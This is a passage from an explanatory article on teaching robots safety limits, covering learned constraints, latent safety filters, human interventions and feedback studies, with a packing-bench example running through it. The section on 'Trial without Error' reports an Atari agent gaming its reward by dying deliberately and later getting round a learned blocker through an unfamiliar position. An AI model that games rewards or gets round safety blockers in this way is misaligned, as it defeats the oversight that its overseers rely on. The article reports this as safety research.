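If the demonstrations at the packing bench all involve heavy boxes, the arm learns to keep 0.90 m away at 1.5 m/s. With light boxes it needs only 0.525 m, so it will be slower than necessary.

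If the demonstrations all involve light boxes, the outcome depends on how the company uses the learned constraint. It can train a new policy with heavy boxes and forbid the states that the light-box constraint forbids. The policy then learns to allow for the longer braking distance, because an arm that brakes too late enters a forbidden state. Qadri and colleagues analyse this use and conclude that the policy may be too cautious, provided that some policy can satisfy the constraint. The company could also use the constraint to trigger the brakes when the arm reaches its boundary. With a heavy box, an arm that starts to react at 0.525 m hits the hand at about 1.1 m/s.

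The paper compares the failure set to a reward, and the backward reachable set to a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward for a particular robot. Like backward reachable sets, value functions don't transfer well between robots. The difficulty therefore comes from learning a prediction instead of the thing predicted, and a limit learned as a failure set should transfer about as well as a reward.

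Qadri and colleagues suggest two remedies but test neither. One is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. The other is to collect demonstrations with several kinds of dynamics and forbid only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. With light and heavy boxes, the second remedy would leave the 0.525 m boundary, and adding more agile arms would shrink the forbidden region towards the point of contact.

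Chirra and colleagues transferred a learned cost from the Point robot to the four-legged Doggo. The result mostly fits the theory, although it seems to contradict it. The cost network used only readings about the surroundings and had a label for every step in the Goal task, so it learned something close to the failure set, and Doggo learned its own way of avoiding that set.

Their Circle task is a better test because each label covered a whole run. A state that always leads to a violation then receives only "unsafe" labels, so the learned cost should include part of the backward reachable set. With the transferred cost, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 and broke the rule in 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. An oversized unsafe region would lower both numbers. However, RLSF also tends to mark harmless steps as unsafe, which would have the same effect, and there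 were only three training runs.

### Turning labelled images into a filter

People can also label the failure set and leave it to a computer to work backwards from there. This is the approach of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It suits failures that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Their *latent safety filter* takes four steps to build:

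1. The robot records camera images, joint readings and actions, including runs that fail.
2. A *world model* learns to compress each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and to predict how an action will change it.
3. A person marks the images that show a failure. A classifier learns to give those latent states a negative score and all others a positive one.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the world model, where accidents do no harm, computes a safety value for each state and a fallback policy that keeps this value as high as possible.

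Leaving out discounting, the safety value follows one rule:

value of a state = the smaller of (its own score, the value of the next state after the best action)

A state's value is the lowest score the robot will encounter if it acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose a bag of candies is still intact and scores 0.8, but even the best sequence of actions leads to a moment that scores −0.5. The state's value is then −0.5, so it is already in the backward reachable set, even though nothing looks wrong in the image.

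While the robot works, the filter estimates the safety value of each proposed action's outcome. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The person doesn't have to judge braking distances or tipping points, because the world model supplies the robot's dynamics. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the idea by letting someone specify the failure to avoid with an image while the robot is in use.

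Switching abruptly to the fallback policy can prevent accidents without completing the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues tested this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), using a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of candies. They deliberately trained the arm's policy on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each row of the table covers 60 trials.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
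|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the action | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled every time it would otherwise have spilled. The researchers trace the problem partly to the yes-or-no labels. The score from a classifier trained on them jumps from "safe" to "failed" at the boundary, so nearly all actions look equally good until the last moment. The researchers added a training term that makes the score change gradually between safe and failed examples, without requiring more labels.

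The smoother score lets the filter search for the action closest to the policy's proposal that doesn't reduce safety too quickly. With one of the paper's settings, each action must preserve at least 85% of the best safety value available. If that value is 0.40, the filter rejects actions with a value below 0.34. The arm can approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. Without the smoothing term, this filter did no better than the switching one.

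No spills in 60 trials is a good result, but the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%. The labels record only whether an image shows a failure, so a smooth score of 0.40 doesn't correspond to a distance in centimetres or a weight in grams.

### What the filters miss

A filter can act only on what its latent state contains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With an ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. Timing was only part of the problem, since the filter with the ordinary camera often intervened early, but its fallback policy left the pan where it was because the world model had not learned that lifting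 it would help.

In a second test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

The packing arm has the same problem with a closed carton, because whether it needs 0.525 m or 0.90 m depends on the carton's contents. A force sensor in the wrist could weigh the carton as the arm lifts it.

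Kim and colleagues also found partial remedies for robots with only an ordinary camera. In the wax task, they trained the world model to predict infrared images as well, and the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often too early. In the rice task, they lowered the predicted probability at which the filter intervenes. Spills from full bottles fell to 14%, close to the target of 12%, but the robot poured from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the model with the touch sensor.

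The information can also get lost after the camera records it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent state didn't retain it. They made 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block made a safe action hazardous, and the filter treated both scenes in every pair alike.

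The filter was set to accept 2% of hazardous actions, and overall it accepted 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were hazardous because of the block. A low average error rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for one obstacle. A separate network trained only on safety labels cut that share to 2.9% and refused 16% of safe actions instead of 30%. With it, the planner reached 72% of its goals, up from 39%, although more runs ended against a wall (6% instead of 1%).

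A world model can also make wrong predictions about things it does represent. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that latent filters can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. To prevent this, they treat a state as unsafe when several networks disagree about what will happen next.

Disagreement among the networks isn't a reliable warning. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and suddenly travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks agreed but were all wrong, and the car hit an obstacle. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the original kind of filter intervened only after a vase had tipped too far to recover.

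Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest safety value among them. The researchers tested it against three other filters, in 120 runs each, on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images about two-thirds of a second late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

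None of these hardware tests has a person in the robot's way. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) comes closer to such a test by putting a camera-based filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid to help it avoid obstacles.

### Average limits and limits at every step

With a limit of 20 cost units per run and 20 steps a second, the arm could press against the co-worker's hand for one second during every delivery and stay within the limit. Over 1,000 deliveries, that adds up to nearly 17 minutes of contact.

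The average limit also weakens the link between the two sets of states. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert must avoid the whole backward reachable set, but their proof requires a limit of 0. With a limit of 20, an arm may enter a state from which contact is certain, as long as the contact is short.

Lowering the average limit to 0 would in theory prevent contact, because costs can't be negative and so average 0 only if contact practically never happens. But no number of test runs can confirm an average of exactly 0. After 1,000 deliveries without contact, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. To rule out contact in advance, an engineer has to work out what the robot can still do from each state, as in the failsafe shield described earlier.

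Researchers who work with learned filters offer weaker guarantees, which differ in what they cover:

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | The mean total cost over many runs stays within the limit | Costs of the right size, the right limit, and test runs that resemble real use |
| Rule at every step | The robot never enters the failure set | A start outside the backward reachable set, accurate sensing, known braking for every load, and an upper bound on how fast people move |
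| Probability per action (Mootz and colleagues) | The filter accepts a hazardous action with at most a chosen probability | Labelled hazards that training never used and that resemble those in real use, and a fallback that always keeps the robot able to recover |
| Bound on prediction errors (Cao and Bansal) | The world model's error exceeds the filter's margin in only a limited share of steps | Calibration runs that resemble real use |

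A small risk per action can add up over a run. In the maze data, about 17% of the recorded actions were hazardous. If the filter accepts 2% of those, the ball enters an unrecoverable state in about 0.34% of actions. Over a run of 60 actions, the chance would be about 18% if the errors were independent. The recorded actions were also random, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's proposed actions for later work.

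The bound on prediction errors is even looser. For a ten-second run with the settings from the tomato experiment, it gives a 75% probability that the error exceeds the margin in at most 56% of steps. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method does not formally guarantee safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, likewise describes latent filters as useful in practice but without strict guarantees.

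The every-step rule must allow for the worst movement the co-worker could make, so it depends on an assumed top speed for the hand. If that speed is too high, most of the bench falls inside the backward reachable set and the arm hardly moves. If it is too low, the guarantee fails when somebody lunges for a falling box. An average limit is reasonable for damage the company can tolerate occasionally, such as scuffed cartons. For hard contact with a hand, it makes more sense to measure the braking distance with the heaviest box and enforce that distance at every step.

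## Stopping or correcting the robot while it moves

A supervisor who labels recordings can mark a delivery unsafe only after the arm has made it. Methods that learn from labels on whole trajectories, such as RLSF and TraCeS, therefore need dangerous runs. Reward learning doesn't, because the reward model improves even when a person compares two harmless deliveries, whereas comparing them for safety wouldn't locate the limit.

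Unsafe runs are harmless in a simulator but can injure someone at the packing bench. If the co-worker stops the arm just before contact, or pushes it away, the robot gets an example of a dangerous motion without anyone being injured.

### How many clean runs show that collisions are rare

Suppose the arm hits somebody in a fraction p of its deliveries, and each delivery is independent of the others. The chance of n deliveries in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest collision rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

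(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 deliveries without a collision. At 50 seconds each, that is 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. A single collision raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the company retrains the policy, the count starts again, because the earlier deliveries tested a different policy.

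Learning is also slow because collisions are rare. If a robot collides once in 10,000 deliveries, a supervisor has to watch 10,000 recordings, on average, to find one example. Collecting a hundred examples would take a million deliveries, and the robot would have to collide a hundred times.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check each action of a program learning to play three slowed-down Atari games before the action took effect. If the person judged an action catastrophic, they replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty. Each decision also became a training example, labelled "blocked" or "allowed". After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier on these examples. This *blocker* then took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

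Nobody minds if a character dies in a video game, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

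Without oversight, the program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so the results in Pong and Space Invaders are impressive. The 50-fold reduction in Road Runner is less reassuring, because a robot arm that takes twenty steps a second would have a catastrophe about every eight minutes at a rate of 0.0001 per step.

Road Runner is harder partly because the character can die in more ways, and partly because the program can score more points by dying. If the character dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where the program earns more points than on the second. An early blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program found another. The character ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably failed because this position looked different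 from its training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also tried the penalty without the blocker. The program never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. After the program had avoided the forbidden zone for a while, further training made it forget to do so, and it had to enter the zone again to relearn. With the blocker, the program still tried to enter the zone about 0.012 times per game. This rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers switched off learning, and to zero when they also stopped the program from choosing actions at random. A robot arm that keeps learning while it works would therefore need its blocker permanently.

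The person could avert every one of these catastrophes at the last moment, but an arm carrying a heavy box may become impossible to stop in time long before it touches anyone. People are also slow to judge what they see. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds on average for each observation, and an arm moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.2 m in that time.

### The hours of watching

The researchers estimate the labour with a simple product:

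time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt to enter the forbidden zone × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Attempts were frequent because the program was untrained. After it learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from a program that cautious would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The researchers expect at least a year for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the character can fall off ledges in many rooms.

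The better the policy is at the start, the longer it takes to collect examples for the blocker. The paper suggests calling the person only when the program approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, or having the program look for catastrophes on purpose, for instance in a simulator.

Newer methods need much less human control, at least for mistakes in the task itself. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A second learned program chose what controlled the arm:

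- the policy in training
- a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path
- a program built from ready-made movements, such as reaching and gripping

This second program regularly stopped helping the policy for a while to measure its progress. A person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on an operator for corrections. The trained policies succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL. Lin and colleagues also tested two tasks without the ready-made movements, and the policies never succeeded at either.

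The 0.77% is how often a person controlled the arm, and it excludes the time they spent only watching. Someone still stood by with an override and used it mostly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The experiments included no count of collisions, so the results don't show whether a program could also take over the safety stops.

### What the direction of a push reveals

A push gives the robot more information than a stop because a push has a direction. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this direction but ignores how hard or how far the person pushes.

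Their robot chooses its movements by *model predictive control* (MPC) rather than with a trained neural network. MPC repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It measures the robot's current state.
2. It uses a model of the robot's physics to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over a short period, such as the next 40 steps.
3. It picks the sequence that does the task best without breaking the safety constraint.
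4. It carries out only the first action, then starts again.

A new constraint therefore takes effect in the very next plan, without any retraining. The constraint has the form

φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0

Each φ is a *feature*, a number calculated from the plan, such as a function of the gripper's height or tilt. Engineers choose the features, and the person's pushes determine the weights θ. A candidate constraint is one set of weights. The weight of φ₀ is fixed at 1 to set the scale, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change which plans are permitted. Labels alone could not set the scale of a learned cost and limit.

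The robot plans by minimising

task penalty − γ × log(safety margin)

The task penalty is lower when the plan does the task better. The safety margin is how far the left side of the constraint lies below 0. As the margin shrinks toward 0, the second term grows without limit, so the arm starts to avoid the boundary before reaching it. A larger γ makes it start earlier.

Xie and colleagues assume that a push, on average, lowers this total when the total is calculated with the person's own weights. They also assume that people push before the arm leaves the region they consider safe. Suppose the only unknown is how far the gripper must stay from the co-worker's face, somewhere between 0 and 80 cm:

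1. The robot tries the middle value, 40 cm. On its way in, the next planned position is 70 cm from the face, and the co-worker pushes the gripper back.
2. For a limit of 40 cm, the plan was already the best balance between task and safety. For any smaller limit, moving back would make the total worse, so the robot rules out everything below 40 cm.
3. The co-worker is assumed to push while the plan is still acceptable, so the robot also rules out limits of 70 cm or more.
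4. It tries the middle of the remaining range, 55 cm.

If the co-worker pulled the arm closer because it was staying too far away, the robot would rule out every value above its current one. With several weights, each push makes two straight cuts through the space of candidates, and one of them passes through the candidate the robot is currently using.

At any moment, half of all possible correction directions would correctly narrow the robot's search, so the person doesn't have to be precise. Pushing much too hard doesn't mislead the robot either, because the method ignores the size of a correction. In a simulated pendulum task, it needed about 12 corrections on average, while a method that treated the size of each correction as meaningful needed about 240.

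The researchers also tested a method that treats corrections as stops that are likely to come near the limit. It learned the wrong constraint when the simulated person intervened early, while the directional method remained accurate.

### The maximum number of corrections

The robot always tries the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space of candidates. Each push then removes at least 1/r of that space, where r is the number of weights. With two weights, at least half of the candidates go each time. The remaining space eventually becomes smaller than the set of weights that would satisfy the person, so the number of corrections can't exceed

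K = log(volume of acceptable candidates ÷ volume of all candidates) ÷ log(1 − 1/r)

rounded up. The table applies this formula to two of the paper's simulated tasks and to a hypothetical one with the same accuracy as the second but more weights.

| Task | Weights | Maximum corrections | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16 | About 12 on average |
| Two-joint arm among obstacles | 5 | 69 | 25 to 30 |
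| Hypothetical | 20 | About 1,400 | Not tested |

The paper gives 17.28 for the pendulum because its calculation omits a factor of π. The limit rises steeply with the number of weights, although the simulated tasks needed fewer corrections than the worst case. A company also has to guess the volume of acceptable candidates in advance, because that volume depends on how particular the co-worker is.

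The limit holds only if the starting space contains the true weights. If it doesn't, the cuts push the remaining candidates towards the edge of that space. After the maximum number of corrections, the robot checks whether its current candidate is almost on the edge and, if so, reports that probably none of the candidates fits. In a pendulum test with the true weights outside the starting space, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

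An engineer can respond to such a report by widening the range of weights. But the theorem's proof assumes that some set of weights would satisfy the person. If the right distance depends on what is in the carton and no feature describes the contents, no set of weights can satisfy the person, so the theorem doesn't apply.

A late push is another problem. Suppose the co-worker wants 65 cm but reacts only when the next planned position is 60 cm away. The robot then rules out every limit of 60 cm or more, including the correct one, and no later push can restore it. The theory requires pushes to be right only on average, but the algorithm rules out limits after each one. Its guarantee therefore depends on how promptly people react, which a study of co-workers beside a robot can measure.

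### Fifteen people teach a robot

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 students, 13 of them men, for three tasks. In two simulated games, the students used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm's gripper through a narrow slot. In the third task, they pushed a real arm by hand while it carried a watering pot past a sink. The arm had to pour more than 50 grams of water into the sink on the way.

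| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

People with no experience of the method could teach a constraint with a handful of pushes, whereas methods that learn from labels typically needed thousands of them. This comparison makes pushes look somewhat more efficient than they are, because engineers had already supplied the physics model, the task penalty and the features.

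A successful trial is also weak evidence of safety. In the drone game, success meant six clean flights in a row, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to 39%. In the pouring task, success depended only on how much water reached the sink, so an arm that also spilled some could pass. The safety constraint in that task covered the pot's position and tilt but not its distance from a person.

The students didn't prevent every collision during teaching either. In one example from the slot game, the gripper still hit the slot after four corrections. The students could reset the game whenever something went wrong, but at a real bench, a separate shield would have to prevent collisions during teaching.

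Most failures came from wrong corrections. In one drone trial, a student pushed the drone up at the start when it should have gone down, and never corrected the mistake. With the real arm, some students may have pushed too timidly because they had never handled a robot. Xie and colleagues suggest tolerating slightly wrong pushes or filtering out suspicious ones before making a cut, but they tested neither idea.

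The learned boundary also matched the top edge of the gate but not the bottom one. All the targets in the drone game were above the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge, and the students corrected it there. With a target below the gate, the same drone would fail. A packing arm corrected only while it delivers to the left side of the bench would have the same gap on the right. One of the main arguments for learning a safety rule separately from the reward is that the rule can be reused in a new task, but this requires corrections along the whole boundary.

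### Learning a limit from safe demonstrations

A robot can also learn about danger without an unsafe run or an intervention, if it knows what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. If an efficient packer takes a detour around a corner of the bench, the robot can infer, as in inverse reinforcement learning, that the direct path is probably off limits.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) build on this reasoning in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method, CF-KKT, knows the task reward and learns a model of the robot's physics from safe demonstrations. It then looks for better-paying alternatives inside that model:

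1. It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and makes 64 copies with random changes to the actions.
2. It predicts where each copy would lead and adds up the reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come.
3. If a copy earns more than the demonstration, the method treats it as unsafe and trains a neural network to score it that way.

No robot carries out these alternatives. The network also learns from the demonstrations, through equations based on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. The idea is that if a small change to a demonstration would have increased the expert's reward, only the constraint can have stopped the expert from making it.

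The researchers prove that if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact, every alternative with a higher reward breaks the constraint at some step. The proof doesn't identify which step, so the method has the same credit assignment problem as learning from a supervisor who labels a whole run "unsafe". It trains the average score over the 24 steps to indicate "unsafe", which can also raise the scores of harmless steps.

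The table shows the average number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step run on five simulated tasks. ICSDICE is an earlier method whose training data also includes runs that may be unsafe. In the last column, CF-KKT has to use a reward model instead of the true reward.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
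| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker2d, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

CF-KKT was safer than ICSDICE on all five tasks, but on the last two it was still far from the goal of no unsafe steps. The title's claim to use no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the policies afterwards, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 recorded steps per task from a dataset that may contain violations, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

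The last column shows the risk of learning the reward from people first. A reward model can predict rewards well and still be wrong about which small changes would increase them, and CF-KKT then draws the safety boundary in the wrong place. Also training the reward model to match the slope of the true reward reduced violations on all five tasks, but a company that has to learn its reward doesn't know that slope.

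One demonstration can be enough when the type of constraint is known. A related method from the same paper had to find the position that HalfCheetah may not cross. From one demonstration, it estimated −2.98, and the true value was −3. It was less accurate on a similar task with the four-legged Ant, estimating −2.05 instead of −3.

The demonstrator has to be perfectly safe and as efficient as possible. The robot will treat a harmless shortcut as forbidden if the packer walks around the corner out of habit, and it will treat reaching across the moving arm as safe if the packer sometimes does it. The method also has little evidence about dangerous routes that would not have earned the packer a higher reward. This may not matter until a new product makes one of those routes more rewarding than the safe ones.

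### Learning from unsafe runs that already exist

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) make the weaker assumption in *OSIL* that demonstrators are skilled but may take risks. The method learns from a large set of successful runs of varying safety and a small set of runs known to be dangerous, with no rewards or costs for individual steps. Since the dangerous runs have already happened, learning from them causes no new harm.

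OSIL first trains a cost model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each comparison pairs a known dangerous run with one from the large collection, and the model learns to give the dangerous run the higher total cost. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the large collection also contains dangerous runs, but most should be right. An extra training term encourages the model to form similar representations of steps from the same short stretch of a run. Across the paper's six simulated tasks, this term made the policies safer without reducing reward.

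The policy then imitates the large collection while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost. Imitation can replace the reward only because the demonstrators are skilled. The weight on cost rises when the policy's actions look more dangerous than the recorded ones and falls when they look safer. Unlike the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian, this weight doesn't depend on a safety limit, so a company can't set the total cost it will accept.

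In the experiments, OSIL was about as safe as a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues also measured the average cost of the worst 20% of runs, which reflects rare accidents better than the overall average does. In the Circle task, results gradually worsened as they reduced the number of dangerous recordings from 50 to 5, because fewer recordings covered fewer kinds of danger.

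Fifty recordings are easy to collect for common faults, such as scuffed cartons. For a collision that happens once in 10,000 deliveries, collecting fifty would take half a million deliveries. That is about four years of work for an arm that makes one delivery a minute, eight hours a day.

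## What people standing next to the robot report

Collisions may be too rare to provide enough training examples, but a co-worker can feel uneasy several times an hour without the robot's arm touching them. If they can report this by pressing a button, the robot gets far more examples of movements to avoid. How useful these reports are for learning a safety limit depends on how closely people's unease matches the actual danger, which only experiments with real people can measure.

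### Twenty studies with real participants

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, searched for studies in which robots learn tasks from human feedback. They screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20. Each study had to involve real participants and measure both how the person affected the robot and how the robot affected the person. Requiring real participants excludes tests with only simulated feedback, such as those of RLSF.

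| Form of feedback | Studies |
|---|---|
| Preferences between options | 7 |
| Ratings, either yes-or-no or on a scale | 7 |
| Corrections | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1 |
| Several forms combined | 3 |

Two studies used both preferences and ratings, so the rows add up to 22. Participants gave feedback through on-screen buttons, language, body movements or brain signals.

Few of the studies resembled shared work in a factory. Coroiu and colleagues cite only five that used realistic mock-ups and three with industrial applications. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 people, and the larger studies didn't include the people who would eventually use the robots. The review may also have missed relevant work, because the reviewers searched only one database and the field has no standard terminology.

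The review counts only one of the 20 studies as measuring *perceived safety*, which covers how dangerous a person thinks a robot is and how comfortable they feel near it. That count looks too low, because the review also describes another of the 20, *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022), as improving perceived safety. Even two studies provide little evidence.

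### Sorting crates in virtual reality

Coroiu and colleagues then ran their own experiment in a setting much like the packing bench. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and sorted the contents of crates by colour. A humanoid robot brought the crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. It stopped whenever it came within a metre of a person or another robot.

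In a feedback window, participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance to other actors". One group opened the window whenever they liked, while the other saw it automatically after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor.

The researchers recruited participants at their own institute's two sites in Germany. Of the 48 people who finished, they excluded four who had given no feedback. The remaining 44 were between 25 and 63 years old, and 30 were men. Each spent up to 15 minutes in the simulation, then filled in questionnaires on perceived safety, mental workload and sense of control. The researchers didn't train the robot on the votes, so the experiment tests the quality of the feedback but not the quality of a policy learned from it.

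### Inverse time-to-collision

For physical safety, the researchers calculated a threat score from the recorded movements:

inverse time-to-collision = closing speed ÷ gap

If a gap of 0.5 m is closing at 1 m/s, the collision is half a second away, and the score is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 per second. At the same speed, a gap of 2 m gives 0.5 per second. A higher score means less time to react. If the gap isn't closing, the time to collision is infinite, but its inverse, the score, is 0, which is easier to use in statistics. For each vote, the researchers took the highest score in the five seconds before the window opened.

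The score is only a rough measure of danger. *SocNavBench* (2021), a test suite for robots that move among pedestrians, calculates time to collision by assuming that the robot and the pedestrian will each keep moving in a straight line at their current speed. A robot that moves close beside someone in the same direction therefore counts as low-risk. An arm that has stopped five centimetres from a co-worker's face would score 0, even if it is about to move again.

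The score also leaves out braking. An arm that is 0.70 m from a hand and approaching it at 1.5 m/s scores 2.1 per second whether its box is light or heavy. In the earlier example, the arm could stop in time with the light box but not with the heavy one.

Researchers disagree about whether time to collision measures physical safety. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) groups time to collision with comfort measures and uses the collision rate to measure physical safety.

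### What the votes reflected

The researchers used Bayesian models, which give a range of plausible values for each effect. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with a probability of 95%, if the model is right. The last two rows of the table show how the log-odds of a thumbs-up change when the measure rises by one unit. (The odds are the probability of a thumbs-up divided by that of a thumbs-down, and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

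| | Person chose when to vote | System asked |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Votes per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 78% | 93% |
| Effect of perceived safety | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Effect of threat to the person | 0.05 | −0.11 |

The effect of perceived safety differs by 1.0 between the groups, with a credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. If a person in the first group who gives a thumbs-up 78% of the time felt one unit less safe on the questionnaire's normalised scale, the model would predict 55%. In the second group, the same drop in perceived safety would leave the share of thumbs-ups at about 93%. The votes that people started themselves were therefore a much better indication of how safe they felt.

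The first group probably gave more thumbs-down votes than the second, even though the second group voted far more often. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 27 thumbs-down in the first group and 14 in the second. This matters for learning a constraint, because a classifier trained almost entirely on "safe" labels has few unsafe examples to learn from.

The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. The model for perceived safety treats one person's votes as independent given their questionnaire scores, but some people vote more generously than others. Allowing for this would probably widen the interval, whose lower end is already close to 0. The four people who gave no feedback were presumably free to choose when to vote, and they may have kept silent because they felt safe.

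For physical danger, the difference between the groups is 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35. A higher threat made a thumbs-up slightly less likely when the system asked for a vote, as it should, but had almost no effect when people chose when to vote. Coroiu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that votes people start themselves are more sensitive to safety violations, but these estimates suggest the opposite. Both effects are too uncertain to establish a real difference, and the robot's one-metre stop had already removed the most dangerous movements.

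The system's questions didn't noticeably increase mental workload, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, so a substantial effect in either direction is still possible.

### When to ask

Coroiu and colleagues conclude that good feedback has to follow a perceived threat immediately. This is plausible, but their experiment changed both who started the vote and when it took place. The system always asked for a vote just as a crate had reached the conveyor, and the researchers acknowledge that finishing a task may have put people in a positive mood. A third group, asked right after the robot had passed close by, would show whether timing alone explains the result.

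The question's wording may also have affected the answers. Because the robot always stopped in time, co-workers could call its distance "sufficient" even if they disliked it. "Did that make you uneasy?" would be a better question, because a co-worker can answer it without knowing the arm's braking distance.

A pressure-sensitive trigger lets people report how threatened they feel without being asked. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026), ten employees of a forklift manufacturer squeezed one harder the more threatened they felt while a large driverless vehicle drove around them. In the real encounters, they squeezed hardest as the vehicle began to swerve, which a vote at the end of the pass would not have recorded.

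A packer with both hands on a carton can't hold a trigger to give feedback. If packers give feedback only when they choose to, an hour without any could mean that the arm behaved well or that they were too busy to object. Asking them a few questions at random moments would help distinguish the two.

### Uneasy without danger, and comfortable in danger

In Howey and colleagues' study, the vehicle passed each worker at three distances, the closest being the minimum that safety rules permit. In the real factory, workers squeezed the trigger in 75% of the closest passes and 20% of the widest. They rated the closest pass on the unsafe side of the scale and preferred a distance of 1.5 to 2 metres.

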